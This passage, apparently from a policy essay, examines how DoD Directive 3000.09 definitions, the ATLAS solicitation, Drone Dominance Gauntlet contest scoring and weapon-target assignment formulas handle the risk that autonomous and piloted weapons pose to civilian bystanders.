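| It destroys a tank and harms no bystanders | No | No |
| It destroys a tank and kills two bystanders, within the limits | No | No |
| It destroys a tank and kills twenty bystanders, beyond the limits | Yes | Arguable if the weapon worked as designed |
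| It attacks a bus that it took for a tank | Yes | Arguable if its error rate met the specification |
| It does not fire because it overlooked a tank it should have found | No | Yes |
| It does not fire because it cannot finish within the set time or area | No | No, because the directive requires it to stop or ask an operator |

The directive's duty to minimize failures concerns unintended engagements. An overlooked tank, the clearest failure in the table, matters less than it seems to because it counts against the weapon only through its mission objectives. On this point the directive is better for civilians than the performance parameters are, since it requires engineers to reduce the risk of force against the wrong people.

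Neither definition counts the two bystanders who die within the limits. The department has a good reason for this, since it would be strange to call deaths a malfunction when a commander foresaw and lawfully accepted them. But the same glossary also determines which harms engineers must design against. A team that shrinks the warhead so that one bystander dies instead of two gets no credit under either definition. It might get credit elsewhere, such as from a commander who prefers the smaller weapon, but by then the service has already chosen which warhead to buy.

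The three limits on collateral damage are joined by "and". The most natural reading is that damage has to stay within all of them, so breaching any one makes the engagement unintended. This can help civilians. If a commander orders an attack with no civilian casualties, a single civilian death counts as an unintended engagement, even if it would have been lawful. Under looser orders, the same death would not count. Testers therefore can't score a trial from the damage alone. Before the weapon fires, they need to write down what the hypothetical commander intended.

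Intent also determines whether hitting the wrong building counts as a failure. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* recounts that early in the war in Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that reportedly outdated data had labeled as a military facility. If the munition hit the building its commanders had chosen, they intended to hit that building but not to hit a school, and the glossary does not settle which description counts. If intending to hit the building is enough, the strike was not an unintended engagement, and whoever kept the data is responsible for the mistake.

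A commander using an autonomous weapon can only describe the intended targets, because nobody picks out the individual objects. If the commander intends to attack "tanks in this valley", the software selects the objects that match that description. A bus clearly doesn't match it. An armored ambulance is a harder case if the order was "armored vehicles", and engineers will have settled how the software treats it long before anyone gives that order.

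### From "resulting in damage to" to "against"

The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage to persons or objects" that operators did not intend as targets. The 2023 definition instead covers force "against" such persons or objects. Human Rights Watch read the new wording as narrower. It feared that the policy would still guard against a weapon that targeted a civilian, but no longer against one that harmed civilians by damaging civilian infrastructure. An unnamed defense official told civil society groups at a briefing on January 30, 2023, that the change was meant to broaden the term to include anything the weapon targeted but was not designed to target.

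The 2012 and 2023 wordings are each right about some cases. Suppose a missile hits a tank beside an electrical substation, and fragments cut off power to a clinic. The 2012 wording counts this as a failure because the force damaged an object that nobody had targeted. Under the 2023 wording, the force was against the tank, so the damage to the substation counts only if it exceeds the limits on collateral damage. Now suppose the missile flies at a bus, misses and explodes harmlessly in an empty field. The 2012 wording does not count this because the bus was not damaged, but the 2023 wording does because the weapon used force against the bus. Counting the miss helps testers, because a recognizer that keeps sending missiles at buses is dangerous even if they miss.

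The practical difference may be smaller than these examples suggest. Both versions contain the same clause about unacceptable collateral damage, which would have been redundant in 2012 if every kind of unintended damage already counted as a failure. A lawyer could therefore reasonably have concluded that lawful incidental harm never counted, in which case the revision only made this clearer. The greatest loss of coverage would then be for indirect harm, such as harm to the patients at the clinic, if the staff who estimate collateral damage count only the substation.

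Human Rights Watch also noted that the 2012 text promised measures that would "ensure" that weapons work as they should, while the 2023 text promises "sufficient confidence", a phrase it uses six times. The newer wording is weaker but more honest, because testing cannot prove that a weapon will always work as it should. But nobody has said how much confidence is sufficient. A tester who accepts 80 percent confidence instead of 95 percent could check the recognizer's 2 percent limit with about 80 error-free passes by civilian vehicles instead of about 150.

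The drafters also changed "shall" to "will" throughout. In a specification, this would turn obligations into statements of intention. The official at the briefing said the change only followed the department's style guide, which tells writers not to use "shall", and was not a deliberate change of policy. The directive still uses "must" for the senior approvals.

### Risks to non-targets

The strongest protection for third parties is in section 4.1.c(3), not in either glossary entry. Before formal development, the three reviewing officials must verify that the weapon's design and its concept of employment together account for "risks to non-targets, consistent with commander and operator intent". This criterion was added in 2023 and had no equivalent in the 2012 version.

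It does several things that the performance parameters do not. It makes people outside the fight a subject of the design review in their own right, whether or not protecting them helps the force win. Because it concerns risk, it can include harm within the limits on collateral damage, such as harm to the two bystanders in the table. It also extends the review to software, since the drafters gave the weapon's "target selection and engagement logic" as an example of what officials should examine. The review comes early, when a change may take a few lines of code. If reviewers were examining the recognizer, they could ask how many civilian vehicles it would attack on a busy road and refuse approval until they had an answer.

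Still, "accounts for" is a weak requirement. The same list requires the design to address and minimize failures, but it requires only that risks to non-targets be accounted for, and a program office might satisfy that with an analysis showing that the risks are known. Officials may also accept a limit on use in place of a design change, because the criterion considers design and limits on use together. For example, a service could say that it will use the recognizer only in empty desert. This can be a good solution, and the directive supports it by requiring commanders to use weapons in a manner consistent with their testing and approval. But it fails if the war moves to a town and the commander has no other weapon to use.

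The qualifier about intent can be read generously or narrowly. On the generous reading, the weapon has to let a commander who wants to spare civilians do so. The recognizer could have a switch between its two tunings, so that a commander near a busy road could accept 80 percent detection in exchange for far fewer mistakes. On the narrow reading, designers need to consider non-targets only as far as a commander would want them to, so a commander who is content to risk many bystanders lowers the standard for the design. Under either reading, there is no actual commander yet when the officials meet, so they have to imagine one. The easiest source is the requirement, which describes what the force wants from the weapon. I think the generous reading is better if the criterion is meant to add anything to the commander's existing duties.

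The directive does not define "non-target". Taken literally, the word covers everything the commander does not mean to attack, including a school bus, a medic, a friendly tank, a decoy and a rock. Grouping these together can hide the danger to people. Suppose testers show a weapon 1,000 non-targets, of which 900 are rocks, sheds and wrecks and 100 are buses. If it attacks 10 buses and no other non-targets, it has attacked 1 percent of the non-targets but 10 percent of the buses. The category also leaves out anyone a commander has targeted by mistake, because that person counts as a target.

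The officials must also check risks to non-targets before formal development, but the list of things to verify before fielding has no matching item. The directive requires both reviews when the department is to develop a weapon and then field it, so a drone that a company develops with its own money and offers for sale might face only the fielding review. That review includes testing under realistic conditions, to a standard that reflects the consequences of an unintended engagement, but nobody has to check the broader risks to non-targets. The "buy-before-build" approach that Hegseth favors could make this route more common.

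### Clearer procedure, few prohibitions

According to Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023), Horowitz called the 2023 revision "not a major policy change" and said the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. Its critics largely agree that it prohibits none. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said it was "not a policy of self-restraint". Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure would give program managers a green light, because they would now know which criteria they had to satisfy.

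In *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, Kahn (2023) defended the revision for much the same reason. She argued that Human Rights Watch had misread the 2012 version as a moratorium, and that some leaders inside the department had likewise mistaken the review for a barrier to developing autonomous systems at all. If she is right, the old text held some weapons back because people misunderstood it. Clearing up the confusion would remove that unintended restraint, and third parties would then depend more on what the reviewers check.

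Directive 3000.09 requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The most persistent misunderstanding is that it requires a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, corrected a four-star general who had described human involvement in lethal decisions as existing policy. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) makes the same correction in its subtitle, "No Human-in-the-Loop Required". Yet in June 2026 a defense official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when troops use autonomous capabilities. If the directive required this, a person could catch an error, such as targeting a bus, before the missile launched.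 Because it does not, preventing such errors depends more on how the directive defines failure and unintended engagement.

The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's ethical principles for AI, but officials acknowledge that projects do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines, according to a congressional watchdog report covered in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026).

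### The update ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the use of AI in national security. News and web searches up to early December turned up no published version of the directive later than the 2023 one.

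The memorandum suggests what a revision might stress. Its opening paragraph praises AI for enabling "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". The instruction to update the directive omits this aim and asks for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The policy the revision must follow calls for AI that is reliable, controllable and lawful, including under the law of war, but its passage on accountability concerns the civil liberties and privacy of Americans. The memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions", so the recognizer is reliable if its requirement allows 2 percent.

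Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask what the department was considering, and told NOTUS he feared it would move too fast to think through the consequences. Horowitz was less worried about the update because he trusted the military to want weapons that work reliably. His argument is fair for weapons that hit their own side or miss the enemy, but it is less reassuring about harm to bystanders, because a weapon can harm them without being any less reliable for the people using it.

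Two outside proposals would change which systems the directive covers. One of them, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, argues that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. It would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. The proposal is meant partly to improve safety and partly to help the United States field such software sooner. Under this definition, the directive's testing and design rules would apply to a program that sends other companies' drones to attack. The definition would not cover a program that only recommends targets for a person to approve, so a mistake like the one at the Iranian school could still fall outside it.

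Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) asks the department to say how tightly an operator must define a specific target group. In its example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one and still count as semi-autonomous. The 2023 glossary already rules out a general class such as "any tank", but it doesn't say how long a particular formation still counts as a specific target group after it breaks up.

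If the swarm is semi-autonomous, it doesn't need the senior review, and no official has to verify that its design accounts for risks to non-targets, even though drones searching a village for scattered tanks are more likely to encounter a bus than drones attacking a column in the open are. The same article describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone but which operators have used with a person making the final decision. Under the directive, such a drone can count as semi-autonomous as long as nobody intends to use it autonomously. A commander who wants to do so needs specific approval, though the switch might only require changing a software setting.

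Neither proposal would change the definitions of failure or unintended engagement. A drafter could protect the people on the bus with small edits, such as requiring the lowest risk of unintended engagements that the mission allows, or repeating the check on non-targets before fielding. The department would then have to quantify that risk, and testers would need a road with civilian traffic to measure it on.

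## What calls for proposals ask for and how test events score it

A bidder's engineers may never see the capability document behind a weapon, but they study the solicitation because they have to win on its terms. In 2019 the Army published a notice about faster targeting for tanks, then added a reference to Directive 3000.09 after alarming headlines. In 2026 the Drone Dominance Program began buying small attack drones mainly on their results in a series of contests. The officials who design those contests now decide much of what drafters used to specify through performance figures.

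### The ATLAS notice

In February 2019 the Army invited companies to Fort Belvoir, Virginia, to discuss the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS). According to Inside Defense, the Army wanted computer vision and machine learning for ground combat vehicles and asked for white papers on subjects such as image processing and fire control. The goal was to "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least 3X faster" than crews do by hand.

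That goal specifies a speed but no error rate. An early notice like this mostly invites discussion, and error rates can be added later, but the way the Army framed speed could already affect the design. Suppose a crew now needs 30 seconds from first glimpse to shot: 18 to find and identify the target, 6 to aim, and 6 for a last look before the gunner fires. Three times faster means 10 seconds. If software can find, identify and aim in 4 seconds, the gunner keeps the full 6-second look. If the software takes 8 seconds, the gunner has 2. Both versions meet the goal, and a human fires in both. If the Army had asked for a threefold gain only in finding, identifying and aiming, those steps would have to shrink from 24 seconds to 8, but the last look could stay at 6.

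Faster software might also protect people. Defense One's *US Military Changing 'Killing Machine' Robo-tank Program After Controversy* suggested that AI could make a raid safer for the people soldiers point their rifles at if it helped soldiers quickly tell real threats from false ones. A crew could use the time saved to look again or to shoot sooner, depending partly on which steps the Army asks engineers to shorten.

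The news site Quartz covered the notice under the headline "The US Army Wants to Turn Tanks Into AI-Powered Killing Machines". The Army began rewriting the notice and drafting talking points. One Army official told Defense One that the ability to identify, target and engage did not mean "we're putting the machine in a position to kill anybody". Another said the Office of the Secretary of Defense had suggested the changes. Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* reports that within hours of the notice appearing, Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was contacting Army counterparts to head off a "firestorm".

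In its new paragraph, the Army promised that ATLAS would be "consistent with DoD legal and ethical standards" and cited Directive 3000.09. It also insisted that a human would always make the final decision to fire. Breaking Defense explained that the Army had changed the wording of the notice but not the program, so the aim of tripling a crew's speed remained.

Citing the directive added less than it seemed to. The directive does not require a human to pull the trigger; the Army had made that commitment itself. With a gunner choosing each target, ATLAS would not need the senior review. The directive did require the Army to test the system and minimize failures, but those requirements apply whether or not a notice mentions them. Michael Horowitz, then a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thought the new wording was a good step. He also wanted any revisions to ensure safety and reliability,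 which would have meant changing the program as well as its description.

Some of the alarm came from the wording. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, told Breaking Defense that "acquire, identify, and engage targets" was essentially the United Nations' definition of lethal autonomy. In the military, "engage" can mean anything from destroying something to having tea with a tribal elder. Soldiers may be used to this ambiguity, but a software engineer has to choose which meaning to build into the system.

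The Army later changed "Automated" in ATLAS's name to "Aided" and presented the system as an assistant that finds and ranks targets for a crew. It is unclear whether any vehicle in service carries it.

### A contest in place of a specification

The Defense Department launched the Drone Dominance Program in December 2025 to buy cheap one-way attack drones, which fly into a target and explode. Most are first-person-view drones, which the pilot steers using video from the drone's own camera. The department plans to buy more than 200,000 of the attack drones by 2027. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, runs the program with the Test Resource Management Center, according to the War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*.

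The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program has $1.1 billion to spend over four phases. In each phase, officials announce prices and quantities, hold a contest called a Gauntlet, and give the largest orders to the highest scorers. Officials wrote on the program's website that they "are buying drones based on how they performed in the missions" rather than on "paper requirements" (quoted in DefenseScoop, *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program*).

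A drone can meet every figure in a specification and still be useless to a tired soldier in the rain, and a contest is more likely to reveal that. But someone still has to choose the targets, what else stands on the range, and what earns points. A company that builds to win will treat those choices much like thresholds in a contract, even if nobody calls them requirements.

### Gauntlet I

About 25 companies brought drones to Fort Benning, Georgia, for the first Gauntlet, which ran from mid-February to early March 2026. Soldiers, Marines and special operations troops flew most of the missions after only two hours of training on each drone. DroneXL (2026) reports roughly 100 of these operators. Zoldi's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*, an account of a talk by program head Travis Metz, reports about 60 operators and roughly 800 flights.

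In the first mission, the pilots had to reach a stationary target up to 10 km away. Zoldi describes the target as a net and says there were waypoints along the route. Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* reports that pine trees weakened the radio signals but nobody was jamming them. The second mission took place in a mock urban area, where pilots searched for a stationary target and in some runs flew one room deep into a building to hit it. Companies could also have their own pilots attack a target with a live warhead. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* reports that this optional strike earned bonus points, while Defense Daily calls it "un-ranked".

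Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* explains that officials combined the results of the two main missions, the operators' opinions and an estimate of each company's production capacity into a score from 0 to 100. Evaluators recorded how accurately each drone struck, how long it took to set up and how long the team took to locate the target. After each mission, the operators answered questions about usability and effectiveness. Metz said the answers to one question, "Would you take this drone to battle?", correlated with all the other data.

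Skycutter, a British company working with the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall, won with 99.3 points. Neros, a California startup, came second with 87.5. Eleven companies qualified for orders, the last with 70 points. The maximum order ranged from 2,500 drones for first place to 1,500 for eleventh. Officials announced a total of 30,000 drones, but *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that the program's order tracker listed only 22,320 in late August. Companies had delivered 13,440 of those. Neros had delivered its full order by early July and received a bonus order for 2,000 more.

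A lone net on a range does not test whether a pilot can tell the right target from the wrong one. The urban search came closer to testing this, since a team could have attacked the wrong object. The accounts by Zoldi, Defense Daily and Inside Unmanned Systems do not mention decoys, stand-ins for civilians or a deduction for hitting either.

The winning drone still had a feature that could help bystanders, a trailing fiber-optic cable up to 20 km long that carried the pilot's commands and the video. Radio jamming can't cut that link, and the picture stays clear until impact, so the pilot has a better chance of noticing a child in a doorway. But the cable also keeps the drone from circling back for a second attack run, so a pilot with doubts in the last seconds may have to choose between striking and wasting the drone. As far as the public accounts show, officials rewarded the drone for reaching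 and hitting its targets, and any benefit to bystanders was incidental.

### What the Phase II request asked for

The program's second solicitation came out in April 2026 through S2MARTS, a contracting channel of the Navy's Crane weapons center in Indiana. The solicitation, *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program*, invited companies to compete in one or both of two missions. In each, the drone's job is to "find, fix, and finish", which in military usage means to locate a target, determine its exact position and attack it.

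| | Long-range strike | Close-quarters assault |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 5 to 20 km | Under 2 km |
| Targets | People, equipment, light and heavy armor | Mainly people, some light vehicles |
| Setting | Buildings, convoys and other targets beyond the pilot's line of sight | Building interiors, trenches, bunkers, tunnels, convoys |
| Warhead | At least 2 kg | At least 0.5 kg |
| Price per drone, without munition | $4,500 | $3,500 |
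| Order, first to fifth place | 8,000 down to 4,000 | 8,000 down to 4,000 |

All the drones had to be able to strike several moving and stationary targets "in rapid succession", in any weather, by day or night, and despite jamming of their radio and satellite navigation signals.

The requirements set a minimum weight for the warhead but no maximum. In practice, weight is limited because a heavier warhead shortens the drone's range and makes the drone harder to carry. But a company that chooses the best weight on those grounds alone has not considered how far the fragments fly or who lives near the target.

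Splitting the competition into two missions may have helped a little with collateral damage. In Gauntlet I, the same drone had to handle both the long-range flight and the attack inside a building. Metz later conceded that it made little sense to send a large, heavily loaded drone deep into a dense urban structure, "with all the attendant collateral damage risk", in Zoldi's paraphrase. In Phase II, a company could offer a close-quarters drone with a warhead a quarter of the long-range minimum, which could reduce the risk to troops outside the room as well as to neighbors.

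Companies first had to pass a qualifier at Camp Grayling, Michigan, in June, where 49 of them flew 79 systems with their own pilots. The pass/fail conditions were stable flight, a working control link, a training munition with a safe/arm display and compliance with limits on foreign parts. Long-range drones also had to fly 10 km, and close-quarters drones had to enter a building through a window and reach an adjacent room amid radio interference typical of a city. Under the request, about ten companies per mission were to receive a paid order for 120 drones and, if they delivered on time, go on to Gauntlet II.

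No gate required a drone or its pilot to recognize a target or to refrain from attacking anything else. The words "civilian", "noncombatant", "collateral" and "discrimination" do not appear in the 18-page Drone Dominance request. Its drafters also did not cite Directive 3000.09, although they expressed interest in drones that recognize targets automatically. The Army had added a citation of the directive to its notice for ATLAS, a system that would help a gunner aim.

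They were specific about what would happen if companies failed in other ways.

| Problem | Consequence in the request |
|---|---|
| The drone misses the minimum mission threshold at the qualifier | Dismissal from the event |
| The 120 drones arrive late | Disqualification and no payment for them |
| Delivered drones break the rules on foreign parts | Possible rejection and loss of payment |
| The main order arrives between five and eight months after award | Payment cut by 20 percent |
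| A drone strikes the wrong target in Gauntlet II | None stated |

For the winner of the long-range mission, the 20 percent cut for lateness could come to $7.2 million on the drones alone.

### Safe to handle, dangerous to stand near

Warhead safety is one kind of safety the drafters did take seriously. Each armed drone needs a safe-and-arm device, which keeps the warhead from exploding by accident and controls when it becomes live. In a separate prize competition for warheads, Drone Dominance Program officials required both a visible indicator of whether the warhead is armed and a timer that keeps it safe until the drone has moved away from the launch crew. Before Gauntlet II, each live warhead also needed approval or a waiver from the military's joint weapon safety review. The review boards work mainly from a safety data package, which DoD describes as a "detailed safety study" of the weapon.

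These measures mostly protect the people who store, carry and launch the munition, and anyone else nearby if it explodes too early. They matter because soldiers will carry these drones in their packs, and a premature explosion could kill a squad. But a drone that flew into an occupied kitchen could still satisfy all of them, because its warhead would have stayed safe until launch, armed on command and exploded on impact as designed.

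Two of the warhead rules could also help protect civilians. Officials required "mission termination or sterilization logic". Termination lets a mission end without a normal attack, so a pilot who sees a family in a doorway could call off the strike if the link still works. Sterilization disables an unexploded warhead, which could protect a farmer who finds the drone in a field a week later. But officials required only one of the two and set no maximum failure rate for either. Companies also had to address the "surface danger zone", the area around a weapon's firing point and target that range staff keep clear because fragments might land there. A commander could use the same data to judge how close a strike may come to a house, but no company had to make the zone smaller.

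The warhead competition prioritized an anti-personnel payload, designed to kill or wound people. Officials also listed selectable effects and detonation methods as desirable. Under the rules, an entry would get credit for offering that choice whether a pilot used it to limit damage in a crowded street or to hit more people with a burst above a trench.

### Gauntlet II and its scores

Troops flew all the scenarios in the second Gauntlet, held at Fort Carson, Colorado, in late summer 2026. The companies were to train them for about three days and did not learn the full scenarios in advance. In the long-range mission, the pilots were to scout, "correctly identify and track enemy assets" such as vehicles and command posts, and attack them from a distance. In the other mission, they were to clear buildings and find and strike targets for advancing ground troops. Both missions included jamming.

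The request divides the evaluation into mission performance, operators' opinions, and the company's supply chain and production capacity. For mission performance, officials promised to "heavily weight" attributes such as deployment speed, mission tempo, strike accuracy and the mental load on the operator. They said they would publish the ranking but not the scoring method. Keeping the method secret makes it harder for companies to game, but it also prevents a company from finding out whether the extra seconds a pilot spends checking a target will raise or lower its score.

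*Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports 1,858 flights by 23 drone models from 19 companies. Perennial Autonomy won the long-range mission, which officials now called deep strike, and Neros won close quarters. The department plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the top five in each mission. *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Neros, which also came third in deep strike, received orders for 14,000 drones and Perennial received orders for 8,000. Those figures match the quantities the request promised for each rank.

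The announced results give only ranks and order sizes, and it is not publicly known whether anyone lost points for attacking the wrong target. The instruction to identify enemy assets correctly suggests that a wrong choice at least earned no points, and a scenario may have included civilian vehicles or a penalty for wrong choices.

A scoring formula that ignores civilian harm can lower a drone's score for having a safeguard, which deters developers more than simply awarding the safeguard no points. In an invented example, a formula awards 10 points for each enemy vehicle destroyed in an hour and counts nothing else. Drone A lets the pilot attack as soon as its software locks on to something. Its team destroys 8 enemy vehicles and hits 2 civilian ones, scoring 80 points. Drone B makes the pilot confirm each target on an enlarged picture first. Its team is slower and destroys 7 enemy vehicles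 but hits no civilian ones, scoring 70.

Drone A wins. A penalty of 3 points for each civilian vehicle would still leave it ahead, by 74 to 70. The order changes only when the penalty exceeds 5 points, or half the value of a correct hit:

> 80 − 2p < 70, so p > 5

Even a public statement that hitting the wrong target loses points would therefore not be enough to show that the contest favored the safer drone. Whether it did would depend on the size of the penalty, how many civilian vehicles were on the range and how much the formula rewarded speed. A strike accuracy score might not help either. If the evaluators measured how close each drone came to the point its pilot aimed at, a drone that hit the middle of the wrong truck would count as accurate.

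### When a soldier is flying

An obvious objection is that people fly most of these drones, and the pilot is responsible for each attack under the law of war. If a pilot in the contest mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, it may seem odd to take points from the manufacturer, because the pilot chose the target.

That reply is strongest for a simple drone under manual control, but the equipment still affects the pilot's judgment. Mistakes are more likely when the picture is blurred or delayed, or when the control screen distracts the pilot at the wrong moment. Officials already score drones on results that depend partly on the pilot, including accuracy and the time needed to find a target, and they account for differences in skill by having many people fly. They could do the same for targeting mistakes by comparing how often a range of pilots choose the wrong target with each drone.

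The program is also moving away from purely manual control. In the Phase II request, officials expected drones with advanced features to do better than those that need constant piloting. They named automatic target recognition, control of several drones by one person, software that keeps a drone locked on to a chosen part of the picture, and "onboard logic" that continues a mission after the command link fails. None of these features was required. At an industry session that Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* describes, officials presented manual piloting as the minimum and the advanced features as a possible competitive advantage.

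Under jamming, the same scoring rule can push designs in opposite directions. Metz told companies that their drones would need either better communications or enough onboard intelligence to hit a target after losing the link, according to Zoldi. A fiber-optic cable keeps a person in control until impact, while autonomous guidance lets the drone finish the attack on its own. If both drones hit the target, they get the same score under a rule based on hits, even though only the pilot of the cable-guided drone can still call off the strike if a bus pulls up.

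Neros said its winning model, the Archer AI, can fly itself to an "operator-selected target" when communications fail. That would normally make it semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. Perennial advertised "precise, autonomous engagement". It is unclear from that phrase who chooses the target, and therefore whether the drone would need the senior review, which does not depend on leaderboard rank.

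The directive, the legal review of weapons and the rules of engagement all apply whether or not the solicitation mentions them, and commanders can forbid a strike that the drone is able to carry out. Safety staff may also impose conditions that do not appear in a public solicitation. NSTXL's *Drone Dominance*, the page where companies apply, lists a "Weaponized UAS Software Safety Program" and a guide to safety data among the documents for Phase III, which opened in September 2026. Safety staff could use such documents to ask how often the software picks the wrong object.

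Points can make a company money, which these other rules mostly can't. In the long-range mission, moving up one place within the top five is worth 1,000 drones, or $4.5 million before munitions. Finishing fifth instead of sixth is worth 4,000 drones, or $18 million. If drone B's maker is sixth and could overtake a rival by removing the confirmation step, its managers have an $18 million incentive to remove it. The engineers may object, and they may be right, but they would need to justify keeping the step on financial grounds.

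Companies respond quickly to such incentives. In Gauntlet I, only 24 percent of the drones reached 10 km. About six months later, all 11 models that officials tested at long distance reached 15 km. Better engineering probably explains only part of this improvement, since the qualifier had already removed drones that could not fly 10 km. Either way, the department got more range because it tested for range and paid for it. The contests also affect which companies survive. Metz expects three or four large producers of these drones to remain in the end, and they will keep whatever design habits helped them win.

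The operators' opinions might correct some of this. Soldiers who must fight beside a drone have good reason to distrust one that locks on to the wrong thing, especially when their own squad is in the next room. But they can report only what they have experienced. If no bus crosses the range, their answers about whether they would take the drone into battle won't reflect how it behaves around buses.

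The Phase II rules gave companies one way to earn credit for protecting bystanders. Entrants that passed all the gates could ask for time in a "demo lane" to show abilities that the standard tests had missed, and officials might count the demonstration toward the overall evaluation. Drone B's maker could park a school bus beside a target and show how the confirmation screen keeps the pilot from hitting the bus. It would then have to persuade the judges that sparing the bus was, in the words of the request, a "mission-relevant" capability.

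## How a requirement becomes an objective function in software

Engineers decide before an attack whether sparing a bus matters to the mission, and they write the answer into the software as a number. They do this because there is no one to argue the question with during the attack, as there is when a company faces contest judges.

Suppose a requirement reads, "The system shall protect the depot from drone attack." An engineer first decides what the software may choose, such as which interceptor to fire at which drone. The engineer then picks a quantity the software can calculate to represent protection, such as the expected value of whatever the drones destroy. Usually several quantities matter, so the engineer weights them and adds them up, or turns some of them into limits that no choice may exceed. The software then searches for the choice with the best total. A planning program does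 this search during the attack, while a learning system does most of it earlier, in simulation, by trying actions many times and adjusting toward those that score well on its reward function.

A requirement to "protect" a depot could mean any of several objectives, and these can favor different shots. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026), a study of how to divide scarce fire among incoming threats, analyzes three: the expected time until all threats are gone, the probability of stopping every one by a deadline, and the number of effective assignments completed before the deadline. If ten drones are coming and the defender can stop nine at most, the probability of stopping all ten is zero whatever the defender does, so software built on that objective would score stopping nine the same as stopping none.

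### The weapon-target assignment formula

The standard mathematical version of this choice is the weapon-target assignment problem. Merrill Flood raised it in 1957, and Alan Manne turned it into a mathematical model later that year, according to *A tri-objective, dynamic weapon assignment model for surface-based air defence*. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, gives the formula in a form that suits missile defense, here with V for value:

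> minimize Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ, while Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ Dⱼ for every j

- i is an incoming threat, and j is a type of interceptor.
- Vᵢ is the value lost if threat i gets through.
- pᵢⱼ is the probability that one interceptor of type j stops threat i.
- xᵢⱼ is the number of interceptors of type j that the defender fires at threat i. It must be a whole number, and it is the only thing the software chooses.
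- Dⱼ is the number of interceptors of type j available.
- Σ means add up the results, and Π means multiply them.

Since pᵢⱼ is the chance of a hit, 1 − pᵢⱼ is the chance of a miss. If the shots are independent, multiplying the miss probabilities together gives the chance that every interceptor fired at a threat fails. Multiplying that by V gives the expected loss from the threat. For example, a defender might face two threats worth 10 and 4 with two interceptors that each hit 70 percent of the time. Firing both at the threat worth 10 gives an expected loss of 10 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 4 = 4.9. Firing one at each threat gives a lower expected loss of 10 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.3 = 4.2.

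The formula has no term for where the debris falls, who lives there, or where an interceptor lands if it misses. It also takes the list of threats as given. If a radar crew enters an airliner on the list, as the crew of the Vincennes in effect did, the airliner gets a positive value like every other entry, and shooting it down improves the total.

Civilians can still count in missile defense. In *Missile Defense is NP-Complete*, smu160 explains that V is the damage the warhead would cause, so a warhead heading for a city gets a high value largely because people live there. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026), a paper on assigning interceptors with little communication between them, describes such systems as designed to "protect vulnerable populations". But the formula counts only the harm the enemy's weapon would do to those people. The force protection parameter in the old JCIDS manual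 had the same gap.

Researchers have added many terms to this formula, mostly to reflect the defender's own concerns. Norkin reports versions that add the cost of the interceptors to the total or cap that cost with a budget, and others that limit the chance of missing a particular target. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) uses two objectives, surviving targets and weapons used. *Multi-Objective Cost Function for Mid-Course Target Assignment in Air-Defense Cooperative Guidance* (Ostermann, Autenrieb and Schwarz, German Aerospace Center, 2025) combines the movement of the interceptors, the risk to protected assets and the feasibility of an intercept.

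Speed is one reason to keep the list of terms short. No known method quickly solves every large case of the problem of assigning interceptors to threats, and a defender may have only a few seconds. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), which uses a language model to assign interceptors, notes that practical systems therefore use simpler scores for each pairing of interceptor and threat, based on mission parameters and the pair's current motion. To count people under the flight path, an engineer needs a population map and a debris model as well as another term, and the software has to consult both within those few seconds.

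Some published versions do count harm to bystanders. *Effect-based weapon-target assignment with minimised collateral damage* (Bogdanowicz, Tolano and Patel, 2016) starts from the effect the commander wants on each target, such as a given probability of destroying it. Its algorithm then looks for the assignment that achieves those effects with the least overkill and collateral damage. This closely resembles the constrained duty that Directive 3000.09 could have imposed but didn't. Other analysts treat target damage and collateral damage as separate objectives and plot the best available trade-offs for a person to choose from.

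A limit on collateral damage would take the same form as Norkin's budget for interceptors, with expected injuries in place of money. Software may choose a different shot depending on whether it treats harm as a penalty in its objective function or as a limit.

### Debris over a town

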